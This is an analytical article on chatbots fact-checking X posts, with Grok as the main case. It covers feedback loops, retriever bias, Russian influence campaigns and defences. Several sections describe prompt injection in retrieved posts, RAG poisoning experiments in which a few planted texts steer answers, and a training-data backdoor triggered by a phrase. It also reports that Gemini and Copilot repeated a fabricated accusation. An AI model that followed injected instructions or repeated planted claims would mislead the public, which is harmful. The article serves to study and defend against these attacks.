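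A chatbot that repeats a wrong answer isn't necessarily relying on its earlier replies. In March 2026, RTÉ reported on a real video of fires along a street in Tehran that Grok had identified as a 2017 wildfire in California. Users supplied footage of the Californian fire for comparison, and Nikita Bier, an executive at X, told Grok to revise its answer in light of a Community Note. Grok repeated its answer and claimed to have checked its sources again. Its earlier replies were in the conversation and may have influenced it, but the video was there too, and Grok may have misread it again.

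Asking about the same video in a new thread would distinguish a loop, in which Grok's earlier replies sustain the error, from a mistake that simply recurs. If the error disappears, something in the old thread was sustaining it, and removing only Grok's replies from a copy of that thread would show whether they were responsible. A loop should also make wrong answers more frequent or more confident over time as people share them, even if no outside evidence arrives, while a recurring mistake should stay about equally frequent.

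### How much confidence a loop can add

A simple model shows how self-retrieval can raise confidence without new evidence. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a claim is true. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, and independent pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying.

Let *E* be the log-odds that the outside evidence supports. In each round of answers, the chatbot reads this evidence again and also takes in a share *r* of its previous log-odds, through posts that repeat its last verdict. Then

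Lₙ = E + r × Lₙ₋₁, starting from L₁ = E.

With E = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the first answer has log-odds of 0.5, or a probability of 62%. The second has 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, or 69%. The third has 0.98, or 73%. Each round adds less than the one before, and the total approaches

E + rE + r²E + … = E/(1 − r) = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25,

which is a probability of 78%. The chatbot has gone from a weak suspicion to fair confidence, and nobody has learned anything new about the bridge.

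| Share *r* that returns | Log-odds settle at | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 100% |

The value of *r* depends on how many repetitions the search returns and how well the model discounts them. It can exceed 1: if a search returned ten posts quoting the last verdict, and the model gave each a fifth of that verdict's weight, *r* would be 2 and confidence would grow faster each round. One recycled answer matters more in Grok's case because its answers tend to draw on few named sources. Most of the shared Grok conversations that Yan and colleagues examined cited fewer than five.

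A loop also delays corrections. Suppose the police deny the collapse and the outside evidence moves to log-odds of −1. Without a loop, the chatbot's next answer would put the probability of a collapse at 27%. With r = 0.6 and a settled value of 1.25, the next answer has log-odds of −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, or 44%. With r = 0.9 and a settled value of 5, the probability falls to 97%, then 90%, then 72%, and drops below half only with the fourth answer after the denial. After that, the loop makes the chatbot too sure that the bridge is standing.

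Real conversations are much more complicated. Grok doesn't answer in rounds or add up log-odds, and people may share a surprising verdict more than a dull one. Nobody has published a measurement of *r* for Grok. A tester could estimate it by giving Grok the same outside evidence with and without posts quoting an earlier answer. If the earlier answer was 62%, and the new one is 62% without those posts and 69% with them, *r* is about 0.6.

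### Experiments with machine-written text

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) tests what happens when a language model using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) retrieves text it wrote itself. The paper builds on earlier evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own output produce less and less varied text. Druck and Smith, who work at the company Graphite Growth, ran 1,528 simulations with three families of models and 1,019 requests for information. The answers collapsed in a similar way in 1,216 of the simulations (79.6%). A single reference written by the model itself could trigger this collapse, because models cited their own text disproportionately, even after Druck and Smith controlled for its quality.

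This suggests that *r* could be well above zero even when a search returns only one recycled answer. Collapse does not always mean error, since repeated answers about whether a bridge has fallen should agree if the evidence is clear. The danger is that they will agree with the first answer even if it was wrong. The simulations also did not involve X, where the chatbot's text competes with thousands of posts by other people.

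A model can only cite what the search returns, and some search systems favour machine-written text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) summarises earlier work in which neural retrievers, search programs that compare meanings, preferred passages by language models to human passages that said much the same. The paper attributes this to training, in which the retriever learns to favour superficial features of machine-written text if the relevant examples share them.

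Retrievers do not always prefer machine-written text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports results for a retriever called Contriever, trained separately on human-written and machine-written versions of one collection. On a measure where positive values mean a preference for human text, it scored +96.4 after training on the human version and −49.7 after training on the language model's version. The paper warns of a second, slower loop in which machine-written text fills the web, companies train search systems on it, and those systems then favour more of it.

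X hasn't published what it trained its semantic search on, so it is unknown whether the search favors Grok's posts or human ones, if either. X could find out by pairing human posts with Grok posts that make the same claim and counting how often each ranks higher. Keyword search doesn't compare meanings, so this bias shouldn't affect it directly. Grok's answers might still match a query well, because they tend to include names, places and dates that a hurried witness leaves out.

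People choose which of the chatbot's answers to share, and they often miss mistakes. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) cites a study of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, in which 52% of the answers contained incorrect information and users overlooked it 39% of the time. Someone sharing a verdict on a distant fire usually can't test it the way a programmer can test code by running it.

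### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to exclude @grok and other chatbots' accounts from X searches. But the exclusions don't apply when the tool fetches a thread, which is where Grok's answers appear. Because the search runs on the company's servers, the company could remove these replies before the model reads them, but a developer using the built-in tool can't. Replacing each answer with a short marker would be better than deleting it, because a later question such as "are you sure?" makes no sense if nothing shows that Grok had answered.

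Excluding Grok's own account doesn't remove other people's posts that quote it. To find these, the company could compare every retrieved post with its record of Grok's past answers. Copied text is easy to match, and since Grok's answers are short, a screenshot often shows a whole one. Checking screenshots costs more because the system has to read text from images. Matching will miss most paraphrases, though searching for phrases like "even Grok says" would catch some of them.

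When a post matches an earlier answer, it is better to ignore the quoted answer and judge the rest than to remove the whole post. Removing every match would also delete corrections. BBC Verify had to describe Grok's false claim to refute it, and Columbia Journalism Review reported that the AI contributor behind the "No Kings" note later posted a screenshot of its own mistake along with a correction. Without the quoted answer, the BBC's correction still contains a reverse image search and matching footage from local television, while a user's post that said "You're sharing fake photos" above a screenshot contains only the accusation.

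A third option is to mark the answers themselves. A hidden label in the post's data would let any company's search system recognise the answer, but the label would be lost in a screenshot. A short visible code with the date and time of the answer would survive a screenshot unless someone cropped it out, and would also show readers how old the answer was. Both marks would be lost if someone paraphrased the answer.

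| Way back into the evidence | Excluding @grok | Matching against past answers | Marking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| @grok posts in search results | Works | Works | Works |
| @grok replies in fetched threads | Fails | Works | Works |
| Copied text | Fails | Works | Works if the user copies the visible code |
| Screenshots | Fails | Works if the system reads images | Works if the code is visible in the image |
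| Paraphrases | Fails | Catches a few | Fails |
| News about the answer | Fails | Finds quotations | Finds quotations that include the code |
| Grokipedia | Fails | Finds quotations | Fails unless articles keep the code |

For Grokipedia, it would be simpler to exclude the whole site from web searches during a fact-check and to follow its citations to the original documents when they exist. Little would be lost, because a Grokipedia article is no better as evidence than its sources.

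Instructing the model to ignore its past statements, as xAI did in July 2025, takes almost no effort and is worth doing as well. But the models that Metales and colleagues tested handled a similar note unreliably, so it is safer to remove the material before it reaches the model.

The company should still keep a log of past answers, with the claim, verdict, time and sources for each. The model should reach a verdict from outside evidence before it sees the log, because the old verdict could otherwise influence the new one and recreate the loop inside the system. It can then compare the new verdict with the log. If the two differ, it can look for the reason, such as a police statement that arrived at noon, and tell the reader that the answer has changed.

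### What happens to past corrections

One objection is that removing earlier answers also removes earlier corrections. Suppose Grok wrongly says at 9 a.m. that a bridge has fallen and corrects itself at noon. A search at 1 p.m. that excludes both answers can still find the rumour on X but not Grok's correction, so Grok might repeat the mistake.

This risk is real, but a correction is only as reliable as its source. If Grok changed its answer because of a police statement, a later search should find that statement, and the log can point to it if the search fails. The statement, not Grok's correction, then counts as evidence. In the "No Kings" case, the evidence worth keeping was BBC Verify's work, not the later Grok replies that cited it. If a user supplied the evidence in the thread, that user's reply also stays, because the filter removes only the chatbot's posts. A correction that Grok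 made merely because someone objected has no source to keep and should be removed.

The system cannot remove only its errors and keep its corrections, because it would need to know already which of its answers were right.

Searching again for every request costs more. About 295 of the requests under Newsom's post concerned the photographs or the deployment. At the earlier estimate of 20 cents for a set of four searches, searching separately for each request would cost $59, while searching once for all of them would cost 20 cents. The company can save most of the difference by storing the retrieved sources for a short time and having the model evaluate them again for each request. During breaking news, it may be able to keep them for only a few minutes.

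The chatbot's own posts are proper evidence only of what it said. If a user asks whether Grok called the Boston footage old, the best source is the reply itself. A screenshot is a poor substitute because anyone can forge one. xAI's instruction not to search on questions about Grok's behaviour could prevent the model from looking for the reply. Checking the log would avoid an open search of X, but it would show only whether Grok made the claim, not whether the footage was old.

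## Handling posts written to mislead the chatbot

Most of the errors described so far can happen by accident. Suppose someone wants people to believe the bridge has collapsed, perhaps to embarrass the mayor a week before an election. This person will look for mistakes the chatbot tends to make and try to cause them, so its errors will no longer be random.

### When an evidence pool becomes adversarial

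An evidence pool is adversarial if someone gains from a wrong verdict, can add to the pool cheaply, and can see the result at once and try again. X meets all three conditions for almost any political claim. Posting is free, and Grok answers in public, so someone who writes a false post can ask Grok about it, read the reply and reword the post. The paywall of March 2026 made this harder for casual users, but a campaign or a government can afford 8 euros a month.

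A low error rate on ordinary questions gives little protection against someone who can keep rewording a false post until the chatbot gets it wrong. If each version has a 5% chance of getting a wrong verdict, independently of the others, then 20 versions have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of getting at least one, and 50 versions have a 92% chance. The poster can then share a screenshot of the wrong verdict and leave out the correct ones.

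Language models have also made publishing cheaper. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined an influence campaign that used 84 websites and found articles on 50 of them in which instructions to a language model were still visible. One article contained a checklist confirming that the text had talked about Putin positively. Anyone with a language model can produce fifty versions of a claim in different words.

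### Four kinds of attack

Flooding means publishing a claim so often that it fills the search results and looks widely reported. It exploits the same weakness as accidental copying, but the author tries to hide the common origin by varying the wording and posting from different accounts.

Impersonation means publishing under the name or in the style of an official body or a news organisation. In the autumn of 2026, fake videos resembling reports by CNN and other outlets accused Democratic candidates of crimes. Some cited a book by a Mother Jones journalist, who explained in the magazine's *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026) that no such book exists. A checker can often expose an impersonation by looking for the report on the organisation's own website.

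Fabricated media and documents, such as a faked photograph of a broken bridge or a forged engineer's report, can be harder to check because there may be no organisation to look up. On 20 October 2026, a video appeared in which a man claiming to be a former pupil of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, falsely accused him of sexual assault. A man with the name used in the video had been Talarico's pupil, but he wasn't the man on screen, and he told a fact-checking site that Talarico had never abused him.

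A post can also contain instructions addressed to the model, which security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved posts as one stream of text, and it can wrongly treat part of a post as an instruction to follow. Flooding, impersonation and forgery can also fool people, but a human reader would merely find an injected instruction odd. Counting independent sources doesn't protect against prompt injection, since one post may be enough.

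### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a European language model, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, or roughly 10,000 a day. The network apparently did this more to get into the training data of language models than to reach human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

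According to Lawfare, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on false claims that the Pravda network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test and disputed the explanation. They reported in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* that 5% of the chatbots' answers contained false claims and 8% referred to Pravda websites, mostly to debunk them. The references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots use these sites when they can find little else, a situation known as a data void.

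A smaller, more recent test by the German broadcaster NDR fits the lower figures. Chatbots named the network as a source in two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

The studies' percentages don't directly contradict each other. NewsGuard began with falsehoods that the network was known to have promoted, so its figure measures how chatbots respond when users ask about those specific falsehoods. A broader set of questions will produce a lower figure. Riddle also argues that the findings on data voids are compatible with NewsGuard's, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. The studies do disagree about whether flooding the web changes a chatbot's answers in general, and the evidence for a large general effect is weak.

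NewsGuard's selection is in one way more realistic for a chatbot that checks posts, because people who tag Grok are asking about a specific claim, often a new one. An attacker can also create a data void by inventing a new accusation, since no newspaper will have written about it. The explanation by Alyukov and colleagues is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

We can learn little about today's Grok from either study. Alyukov and colleagues compared Grok-2 with Grok-3, but they used only seven prompts, each asked four times. They also left web search up to each chatbot, as in normal use, so their results mix the effects of training and retrieval. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cautions that "groomed" behaviour may not last as companies update their models. The problem persists in general, though, and in January 2026 NewsGuard still reported a false-claim rate of more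 than 28% across 11 AI tools.

TildeOpen's developers responded by removing the network's websites from their training data, using lists of known disinformation sites and sites under EU sanctions. A chatbot could easily block the same sites in its web searches. Such lists are less useful on X, where an account can be new and its operator can open another if X suspends it.

### The fabricated allegations against Sherrod Brown

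On 26 October 2026, eight days before the American midterm elections, an X account posted a one-minute video in the style of Cleveland 19, an Ohio television station. The video falsely claimed that four former staff members had accused Sherrod Brown, the state's Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual assault.

Thompson's *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026), written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, compared the video with the broadcast it imitated. The video opened with real footage from 21 October of a newsreader introducing a report about an advertisement in the race for governor. An AI-generated voice then replaced hers. Thompson found none of the video's allegations on the station's website, Google News or Yahoo News. In *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB, a former intern whose photograph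 appeared in the video called the claims attributed to her "completely made up".

NewsGuard published a report on the video the next day. In the passage Thompson quotes, it attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, based on the video's format and how it spread. An anonymous research group, the Gnida Project, had already reached the same conclusion. Darren Linvill, a professor at Clemson University, found that accounts sharing the new videos had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material, according to NDTV's *Russia-Linked AI Videos Target Midterms Candidates, Spread Disinformation*. This evidence is circumstantial, and the Russian embassy has denied interfering in American elections in the past, but the video is fake regardless of who made it.

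Craig Unger, a journalist and fierce critic of Musk, reports Grok's response in *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*. When he asked about the allegations, Grok answered that they were "a fabricated narrative from the Russian Storm-1516 disinformation operation". Grok's answer was therefore correct in the one exchange he describes, and the Brown case is not an example of planted posts misleading it.

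Grok's answer to Unger isn't strong evidence that it can resist such posts either. Grok named Storm-1516, but researchers had first made that link public on 26 October, so it probably had their work or reports based on it to draw on. It might have answered differently in the first hour. Unger doesn't give the wording of his question, which could have influenced the reply. A conversation with a journalist also may not match what the public bot told people in threads.

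Grok also told Unger that four accounts spreading the allegations had more than 3 million views, while two posts debunking them had about 5,000. These are the chatbot's own figures for a handful of posts, and nobody appears to have checked them. If they are roughly right, the false posts were viewed far more than the debunkings, but Grok still reached the correct answer. A good web page or a single well-informed post may have been enough for it to do so.

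Other chatbots did worse with the Talarico video. Almost 24 hours after it appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when NewsGuard asked whether anyone had accused him of sexual abuse. So did Google's AI Overview, which cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes these results and does not list Grok among the failures. It adds that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots. The group's intention makes little difference to the design of a defence, because a video made to deceive voters misleads a chatbot in the same way.

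### How many planted texts an attacker needs

Computer scientists have measured how easily planted text can change a model's answer, though mostly with fixed collections of documents. In the best-known early experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts per question to databases of millions of texts. The models then gave the researchers' chosen answer about 90% of the time.

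In the main tests, the search returned only five texts for each question, and the planted ones usually took most of those places. The planted texts mattered because they made up close to 100% of the results, even though five texts are a tiny share of a pool of millions.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later reduced the number of planted texts to one per question and reported higher success rates than earlier attacks. This is a more serious problem because a model reading several texts together can follow one false text even when the others are honest.

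A real attack on X could be harder than in these experiments, where the attacker knows the question and the collection stays the same. On X, Grok chooses its own search terms, the planted posts must outrank thousands of others to be among the few it retrieves, and X may suspend the attacker's accounts. Grok can also search the web, where the sheriff's office may have denied the story. But an attack could also be easier, because the attacker often writes the queried post as well as the supporting ones. The queried post's wording is likely to shape Grok's search, so the attacker has a good idea of what the planted posts should match.

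The two laboratory experiments show that a few texts can be enough to mislead a chatbot once a search returns them. Neither experiment tested the public bot, and the results don't show how often this happens on X.

Centrum.cz cites research by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to affect a model, whatever its size. The experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, which is a different task from making them repeat a false story about a senator. The figure also applies only to training data, not to posts that Grok finds in a search.

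### Judging each post separately

One defence is to have the model judge each source separately and then combine the judgments by a fixed rule, which limits how much any single planted post can affect the result. Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024).

Suppose that the bridge is standing and a search returns ten posts. Six are from people who say it is open, and four are planted posts that say it has collapsed. If the model reads all ten together, one planted post can change how it reads the rest, for example by claiming that every photograph of the intact bridge is old. With separate judgments, the system works like this:

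1. The model reads one post together with the claim, and nothing else. It answers "supports", "contradicts" or "no useful information".
2. The system repeats this for the other nine posts, starting afresh each time.
3. Ordinary software counts the answers, and the side with more votes wins.

The result is six votes to four against the collapse. The planted posts can't affect the six honest votes, because the model never processes planted and honest posts together. Even an instruction hidden in a planted post can change only that post's vote. But if six of the ten posts are planted, the false claim wins by six votes to four.

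This can be stated as a guarantee. Say that without an attack, *T* of the retrieved posts would vote for the truth and *F* for the falsehood. The attacker then pushes *m* posts out of the results and puts planted ones in their place. In the worst case, every post pushed out would have voted for the truth, leaving T − m votes against F + m. The truth still wins if

T − F > 2m.

| The ten posts before the attack | T − F | Planted posts the vote can withstand |
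|---|---|---|
| 10 true | 10 | 4 |
| 6 true, 1 mistaken, 3 with no useful information | 5 | 2 |
| 3 true, 1 mistaken, 6 with no useful information | 2 | 0 |

The last row is probably typical of the first minutes after an event. In that row, one planted post can produce a tie and two can reverse the result. A designer can require a larger lead before the chatbot gives a verdict. This makes a reversal harder, but the chatbot will more often give no verdict.

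The guarantee also covers only the posts the model reads. If 50 of the 1,000 posts about the bridge are planted and the other 950 are honest and correct, the chance that a random draw of ten includes six or more planted posts is about two in a million. But if the accounts behind the 50 posts like and repost one another until their posts take the first ten places in a Top search, all ten votes will be for the collapse, and an accurate count will still give the wrong verdict. So the defence needs a search that the attacker can't easily dominate, such as a random sample or fixed places for different types of source.

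*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) develops the approach for web search. It looks for the largest group of documents that don't contradict one another and favors those that rank higher. Favoring them makes sense if a high rank reflects a site's reputation, but in a search that ranks posts by engagement, it would give the attacker a second advantage. A chatbot using X would therefore need another measure of reliability.

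The queried post can also contain instructions to the chatbot. Each of the ten judgments needs the claim, but if the system copies the whole post into each one, those instructions reach every vote. It is safer to reduce the post to a short factual statement first, such as "the bridge on Route 9 collapsed this morning". The model that writes this statement still has to read the post, so the system should accept only a single plain claim from that model and reject anything else.

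Reading each post separately also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. A reply saying "that photo is from 2019" is meaningless without the photo, and two pictures of the same blue lorry from opposite banks corroborate each other only if someone compares them. A designer can keep a post together with the reply that corrects it, but a planted reply can then make the system misjudge an honest post. Ten judgments also cost more than one. Six honest posts may all repeat one person, so the system should group copies first and give each group one vote.

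### Other defences and the people they would silence

The simplest filter is a minimum account age. The account that first posted the Talarico video was about a month old, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026), so a three-month minimum would have excluded it. But three large verified accounts previously used by Storm-1516 reposted the video about 12 hours later, so the filter would have kept it out of the chatbot's evidence for half a day at most. The filter would also exclude a resident who joins X to post a photograph of a local flood, and a whistleblower who opens a new account because using the old one would be dangerous.

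An account's record is more useful than its age. Linvill's finding suggests that a system could have recognised some of the accounts spreading the Brown video by their earlier posts. But people who share a fake are often mistaken rather than dishonest, and some will later witness real events. A sensible system would give less weight to material such an account shares from others but still examine its original photographs.

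The system can counter flooding directly by grouping accounts that repeatedly post the same things at about the same time, and giving each group one vote or a few places in the results. In the example with six planted posts, the false claim would lose by four votes to one if the system recognised all six accounts as one cluster. However, the system may also group honest accounts, because members of a trade union or residents of a small town follow one another, share the same links and post at the same moments. After a real collapse, it might count dozens of witnesses as one. Counting original pictures separately can reduce this problem, although attackers can fabricate those too.

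Treating retrieved text as data and never as instructions silences almost nobody. A witness who writes "Grok, look at the county's website" can't direct the chatbot, but it can still decide to visit the site. The person who tagged Grok can still ask a question. The rule is hard to enforce, because developers can mark retrieved posts as quotations and train the model not to follow orders in them, but neither measure is certain to work. Developers should therefore also limit what an instruction can do if the model follows it. A component that reads posts should only be able to return a vote.

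Delaying answers when a topic surges gives reporters and officials time to respond. A one-hour delay would not have prevented the errors in the Talarico case, because chatbots were still making them the next day. Waiting until the chatbot found a relevant report from an established source might have worked better. A long wait would harm people who urgently need an answer, such as a driver asking whether a bridge is safe, and people in small places where established sources may never report the event.

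If a surge of posts pauses the chatbot's verdicts, an attacker can also create a surge to hide a true report. The trigger should therefore depend on the number of separate origins, not the number of posts, and the chatbot should keep passing along official warnings during the pause.

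## Deciding how much each kind of source should count

After a chatbot has grouped copies and set aside planted posts, the remaining sources may still contradict one another, as when a ministry, a news agency and a passer-by give different accounts. The chatbot then has to decide how much each report should change the estimated probability that the claim is true. The search ranking has in effect given some posts no weight by leaving them out, but the chatbot can weigh the rest more carefully.

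### What a source weight should reflect

Suppose a chemical plant outside a town exploded this morning. Nobody disputes the explosion, but a user asks the chatbot about a post that says it killed workers. How much each source should count depends on how well placed it is to know about any deaths, how accurate it has been in the past, what it stands to lose if it is wrong, whether it has a stake in the claim, and how well its identity has been proven.

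A source's access to the facts matters most, because a source that couldn't have known adds no evidence. A nurse at the hospital can know that a worker has died, but a man filming from a hill two kilometres away can't. A record of accuracy helps only if it covers similar subjects, so years of posting correct football scores are a poor guide to how well someone reports industrial accidents.

A news agency that reports a false death has to send a correction to every subscribing newspaper, whereas an anonymous account that does the same can delete the post and keep posting, and may already have earned money from it.

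A source's stake in a claim can make its statements count for less or more. If the labour ministry inspected the plant last month and found nothing wrong, it has a reason to play down the accident. Its denial of any deaths therefore counts for less, and its announcement of a death counts for more.

None of this helps if the account doesn't belong to the ministry. Unlike a paid checkmark, a link to the account from the ministry's own website is good proof of identity.

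It is better to use all five of these things together to estimate the two probabilities in the source's likelihood ratio, which are how likely it was to post what it did if a worker had died and how likely if nobody had. Scoring the five separately and adding up the scores would be a mistake, because strength in one can't make up for a complete lack of another. An honest minister with a proven identity still doesn't know whether anyone died if the hospital hasn't told him.

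### Six posts about one explosion

The table does this for six sources. All the numbers are invented, and a real checker would have to defend each one.

| Source | What it posts | Chance of this post if a worker died | Chance if nobody died | Illustrative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour ministry's official account | There was an explosion, but no one has died | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
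| Wire agency, which sells news to other outlets | One worker has died, according to the hospital | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Local reporter | A nurse says that one worker has died | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Eyewitness video | A fireball and, later, an ambulance | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Anonymous aggregator, which reposts other people's news | "BREAKING: many dead" | 55% | 50% | 1.1 |
| Paid-verified commentator | "They are hiding dozens of bodies" | 30% | 30% | 1 |

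The ministry's ratio is below 1, so its post lowers the probability that someone died. The ratio would be lower if we knew the ministry had heard from the hospital before posting. The reporter's ratio is lower than the agency's because she is relying on one nurse, while the agency has the hospital's word. The video is good evidence of a large explosion, which is more likely to kill someone than a small one, but it doesn't show anyone dying.

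The aggregator reposts almost anything dramatic. Its ratio is slightly above 1 only because some false rumours die out before they reach it. The commentator would have posted the same thing whether the rumour was true or false.

If the odds of a death start at 1 to 4, and the reports are independent given the truth, the result is

1/4 × 0.5 × 8 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 1 = 6.6, or a probability of 6.6/7.6 ≈ 87%.

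Most of the increase comes from the agency and the reporter. Without them, the probability would be 17%, slightly lower than at the start, even though two accounts would still claim that people died and only the ministry would deny any deaths.

The probability is sensitive to the agency's ratio. It would be 77% if the ratio were 4 instead of 8, and 93% if it were 16. If the agency had taken its story from the reporter's post, the two should count as one piece of evidence. Dropping the reporter's factor of 4 lowers the probability to 62%.

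Doubt about who runs an account also has a large effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agency's account is an impostor's, and that an impostor would report a death half the time whether or not there had been one. The chance of seeing the post is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42% if a worker died, and 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% if nobody did. The ratio for the agency's post falls from 8 to 3, and the final probability from 87% to 71%. The chatbot could remove most of this doubt by looking for the story on the agency's own website.

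### The same source on a different claim

The ministry's ratio of 0.5 applies only to the claim that someone died. If a user asks whether the ministry has denied any deaths, its post is conclusive unless the account is hacked or fake. The post is also strong evidence that the explosion happened, because a ministry would be very unlikely to announce a nonexistent accident at a plant it had just inspected. A ratio of 50 might be reasonable for that claim.

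The weight given to the other sources changes too. The video would count for far more on whether there was an explosion, if it is new and shows this plant. The nurse is a good source on deaths at her hospital but a poor one on what caused the blast. An individual's expertise can even outweigh an institution's usual advantage. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

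A chatbot should therefore split a queried post into its separate claims before weighing the evidence. "Ministry admits gas leak killed twelve" claims that the ministry admitted this, that gas caused the explosion and that twelve people died. The ministry's post would be strong evidence against the first claim, no evidence about the second and only weak evidence against the third. An answer that reads "false, according to the ministry" would not distinguish between the three claims.

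### What xAI told Grok about the media

xAI's published instructions on sources have been broad statements of attitude, not weights for particular sources and claims. The system prompt that it published in May 2025 for the bot on X included the sentence "You are extremely skeptical" and told the bot not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", as quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk's chatbot can be non-woke or truthful, not both*. A separate prompt covered the "Explain this Post" button. According to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, it asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary".

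Not deferring blindly is good advice for reading the ministry's denial, but the sentence applies that doubt only to mainstream authority and media. A model that followed it closely could give the wire agency less weight without also lowering the weight of the anonymous aggregator, which would make the answer worse.

In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, considered this instruction more aggressive than the May wording (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints the Grok 4 prompt, in which this instruction comes right after one to look for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" when a controversial question needs a search.

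Taken literally, the line about bias covers opinions, so it would apply to a columnist who writes that the plant's owners are greedy but not to an agency that reports a death confirmed by a hospital. A language model may not keep to that distinction. The advice to represent all parties is useful for searching, since it should bring in the ministry, the owners, the trade union and the residents. It doesn't help with weighing them, because a party to a dispute may not know the fact being checked.

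One version of the prompt was more even-handed. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Grok 4 prompt, tells the assistant to assume that "media and X users" are biased, and allows politically incorrect claims only with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The reprint in *Don't Change My View* names only the media, so it is unclear how long xAI kept the mention of X users.

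The wording for X was also changing quickly. On 11 July, xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", then went back to an earlier prompt four days later, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

None of these wordings is necessarily in use today. According to its GitHub page in September 2026, xAI last updated its published prompts on 18 November 2025, several models ago. That month it added a ban on "snarky one-liners", The Verge reported in *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. An unofficial copy of the assistant's prompt from February 2026 contains neither the line about media bias nor the one about representing all parties.

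The published prompts may also differ from those the bot receives. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it blamed a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found no such line in the history of xAI's published prompts.

### What the instructions have been shown to change

The best public test comes from the *New York Times*, whose reporters put 41 political questions, written by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API and repeated them with system prompts xAI had used at different times. In one example reported by The Decoder, Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, it did not choose, citing a lack of neutral statistics. Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with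 more violent incidents.

By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved right. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version that ran without these editorial instructions gave more neutral answers.

The test is good evidence that changing the prompt changes Grok's political answers. It can't isolate the effect of the sentence about the media, because the reporters swapped whole prompts, each containing several instructions. The July prompt also included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, which could explain much of the shift by itself. And judging which side is more violent is a very different task from checking whether a worker died this morning.

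Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond. That is an expert's opinion about chatbots in general, and nobody has published a test of the media sentence in Grok's prompt. It would be easy to test by giving Grok the same factual claims with the full prompt and again with only that sentence removed, then comparing which sources it cites and how often it is wrong.

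Grok's citations suggest that the instructions had a limited effect on its choice of sources. Mantzarlis found that it still relied on mainstream outlets in 2026. When Grok-2 was tested before the German election of February 2025, it also cited some X posts, and Marina Adami could find no pattern in which ones it chose. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the posts varied in popularity and that only some of their authors had blue ticks. It is mildly reassuring that Grok didn't seem to favour paid accounts, though the model is old and the questions were about an election, not rumours.

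### Whether language models notice who is speaking

A standard retrieval system ranks documents by how closely their meaning matches the question, regardless of who wrote them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a plausible falsehood can therefore rank as high as a reliable report. Any judgment about sources must come from something added to the ranking or from the language model that reads the results.

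Models respond to a source's name. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, each model saw two tables that disagreed about one detail and chose which version was right. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, then added a source above each table and measured the change. For example, if a model's probability for one birth date rose from 50% to 62% when that table was attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media user, its preference for the registry would be 12 percentage points.

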